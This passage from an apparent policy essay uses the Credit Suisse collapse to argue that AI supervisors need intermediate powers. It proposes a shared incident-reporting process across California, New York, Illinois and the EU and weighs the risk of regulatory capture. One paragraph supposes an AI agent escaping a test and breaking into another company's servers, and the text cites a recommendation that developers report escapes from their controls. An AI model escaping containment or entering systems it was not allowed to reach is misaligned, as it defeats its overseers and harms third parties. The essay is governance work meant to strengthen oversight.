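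Credit Suisse shows that such a system can still fail. FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator, reviewed the bank on site 108 times from 2018 to 2022. It identified 382 points that required action and rated 113 of them as high or critical risks. According to FINMA (2023), it also intervened in the bank's capital, management and pay, and restricted some of its business. In summer 2022 it told the bank to prepare for the sale of some businesses, and later for the sale of the whole company.

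Credit Suisse nevertheless ran out of money in March 2023, and the Swiss authorities forced it to merge with its rival UBS. A parliamentary inquiry blamed years of mismanagement at the bank but found that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger (Wenger, 2025, *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*).

FINMA says that it exhausted its legal powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that it never used the strongest one, withdrawing the bank's licence. Both could be partly right, because withdrawing the licence of such a large bank might have caused the crisis that FINMA wanted to prevent. A power that is too destructive to use gives a supervisor little leverage. Revill and Illien reported that FINMA afterwards asked for stronger powers, including the ability to impose fines.

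The supervisors had found hundreds of problems, so another team of inspectors would mostly have found more. They lacked a way to make the bank correct the causes in time. An AI supervisor would therefore need powers between writing a critical report and closing the company, such as halting a single training run or release. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September suggests that a developer can survive such a halt.

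The comparison with banking is also limited because supervisors can check a bank's capital against a required ratio, but no similar number exists for the safety of an AI model. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies should at least publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. They see a warning sign when a company starts its next model while serious findings about the last one remain unresolved, but they don't treat the ratio of build time to review time as a safety score.

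An AI supervisor might be able to speak more openly than a bank supervisor. A public warning can lead a bank's customers to withdraw their deposits, which can cause the bank to fail within days. An AI developer could lose sales after a warning, but it has no deposits for customers to withdraw.

### One incident report for several authorities

Frontier developers currently report incidents under separate laws with different deadlines and definitions. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Scott Singer and colleagues count the sorting of information about incidents among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. A common report could use New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline, keep the shorter existing deadlines for the gravest cases, and work as follows:

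1. The developer sends one factual account to all the authorities at once. It states what happened, which models were involved, whose systems they reached and whether the danger is over. The company's safety committee, any supervisor or evaluator on site, and the victim receive the account too, apart from details that would help an attacker.
2. The developer preserves the original logs. An evaluator chosen by the authorities compares them with the account, and the victim can send its own version.
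3. One authority asks the common factual questions and shares the answers. The others can ask more questions and look at the logs themselves.
4. Each authority decides under its own law whether the company did anything wrong and what should happen next.

LawAI recommends requiring developers to report any escape from their controls. The authorities, not the company, would then decide whether the event mattered under each law. A company would be more willing to report early if the law stated that a report was not an admission of fault.

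Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and enters another company's servers. Suppose also that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each ask the developer 40 factual questions, and 30 of these are the same for all four. If the developer filed four separate reports, it would give 160 answers. With a common report, it would answer the 30 shared questions once and each authority's ten remaining questions separately, for a total of 70 answers.

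| Task | Separate reports | Common report |
|---|---|---|
| First account | Four reports with different deadlines | One report |
| Factual questions | 160 answers | 70 answers |
| Logs | Up to four requests | One preserved set, open to all four |
| Checking the facts | Each authority does what it can | One evaluator's check and the victim's account |
| Legal judgement | Four separate decisions | Four separate decisions |

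The judgements remain separate because the authorities apply different standards. The European Commission would consider whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risk. California's attorney general would consider whether it had broken its own safety framework or misled the public. A developer could follow its framework and still do too little under European law. The developer's safety committee would decide whether the tests could resume, and a court could later award damages to the victim.

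One authority's decision should not end the matter for the others. Scott describes a case in which BT lost a court challenge to new controls on unfair competition introduced by Oftel, the UK telecoms regulator. When a parliamentary committee later criticised Oftel for becoming "prosecutor, judge and jury", its head replied that the judges were the people who mattered and had settled the issue. But the judges had ruled on whether the controls were lawful, and a legislature can still ask whether they are good policy.

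California's Office of Emergency Services would be a poor choice to lead fact-finding because it can't compel a company to answer questions. The state's attorney general could do so with a subpoena, and the European AI Office has similar powers. Either would need legal permission to share confidential answers with the others. American states might also be reluctant to depend on a European lead, and European regulators are just as likely to be reluctant to depend on an American one.

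The common report would be useful even if nobody gained a new power to stop a model. If the company had accepted a supervisor of the kind Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, that person could order a short emergency halt, which only the independent body could extend. The company could appeal quickly. The Commission could still use its own power to restrict or recall a model, even if the supervisor had let a test continue.

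### The danger of a single point of capture

A developer that faces several separate authorities has to persuade all of them, but under a coordinated system it might need to persuade only the lead authority. That authority's staff might ask easy questions because they hope for jobs at the company, and every other authority would then receive incomplete answers. In the earlier example, a lead authority that leaves out 10% of the problems does as much damage as a company that leaves them out.

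Coordination also creates other targets for attack or misuse. A hacker who broke into a shared store of logs could learn about several developers' weaknesses at once. A government could use a register's power to suspend models against a company it disliked. Some observers suspected that motive when the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The best reply is that the present system already has a single point of failure, because the separate authorities all rely mainly on what the company tells them. A common report with preserved logs, an evaluator's check and the victim's account would make them less dependent on one source, provided that every authority could still examine the evidence directly. A captured lead authority would then be in the position of Scott's prison controller, and other officials could notice what it left out.

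Further rules could reduce the remaining risk. The lead could pass to a different authority after a fixed period. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to record its decisions not to act, so that somebody can review them, and to publish any limits on its access. They also propose a waiting period before a supervisor's staff can join the companies they oversaw. A government that suspended a model would have to give reasons and face a prompt appeal. The logs could stay on the company's premises, with a sealed copy elsewhere to reveal any changes.

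These rules would work less well if the same few people did all the checking. An evaluator who approved a developer's safety tests has a reason to defend that judgement if an incident later occurs, so the authorities should choose someone else to check the incident report. Finding a different evaluator may be the hardest part of the arrangement, because few people are qualified and companies and governments are competing to hire them.
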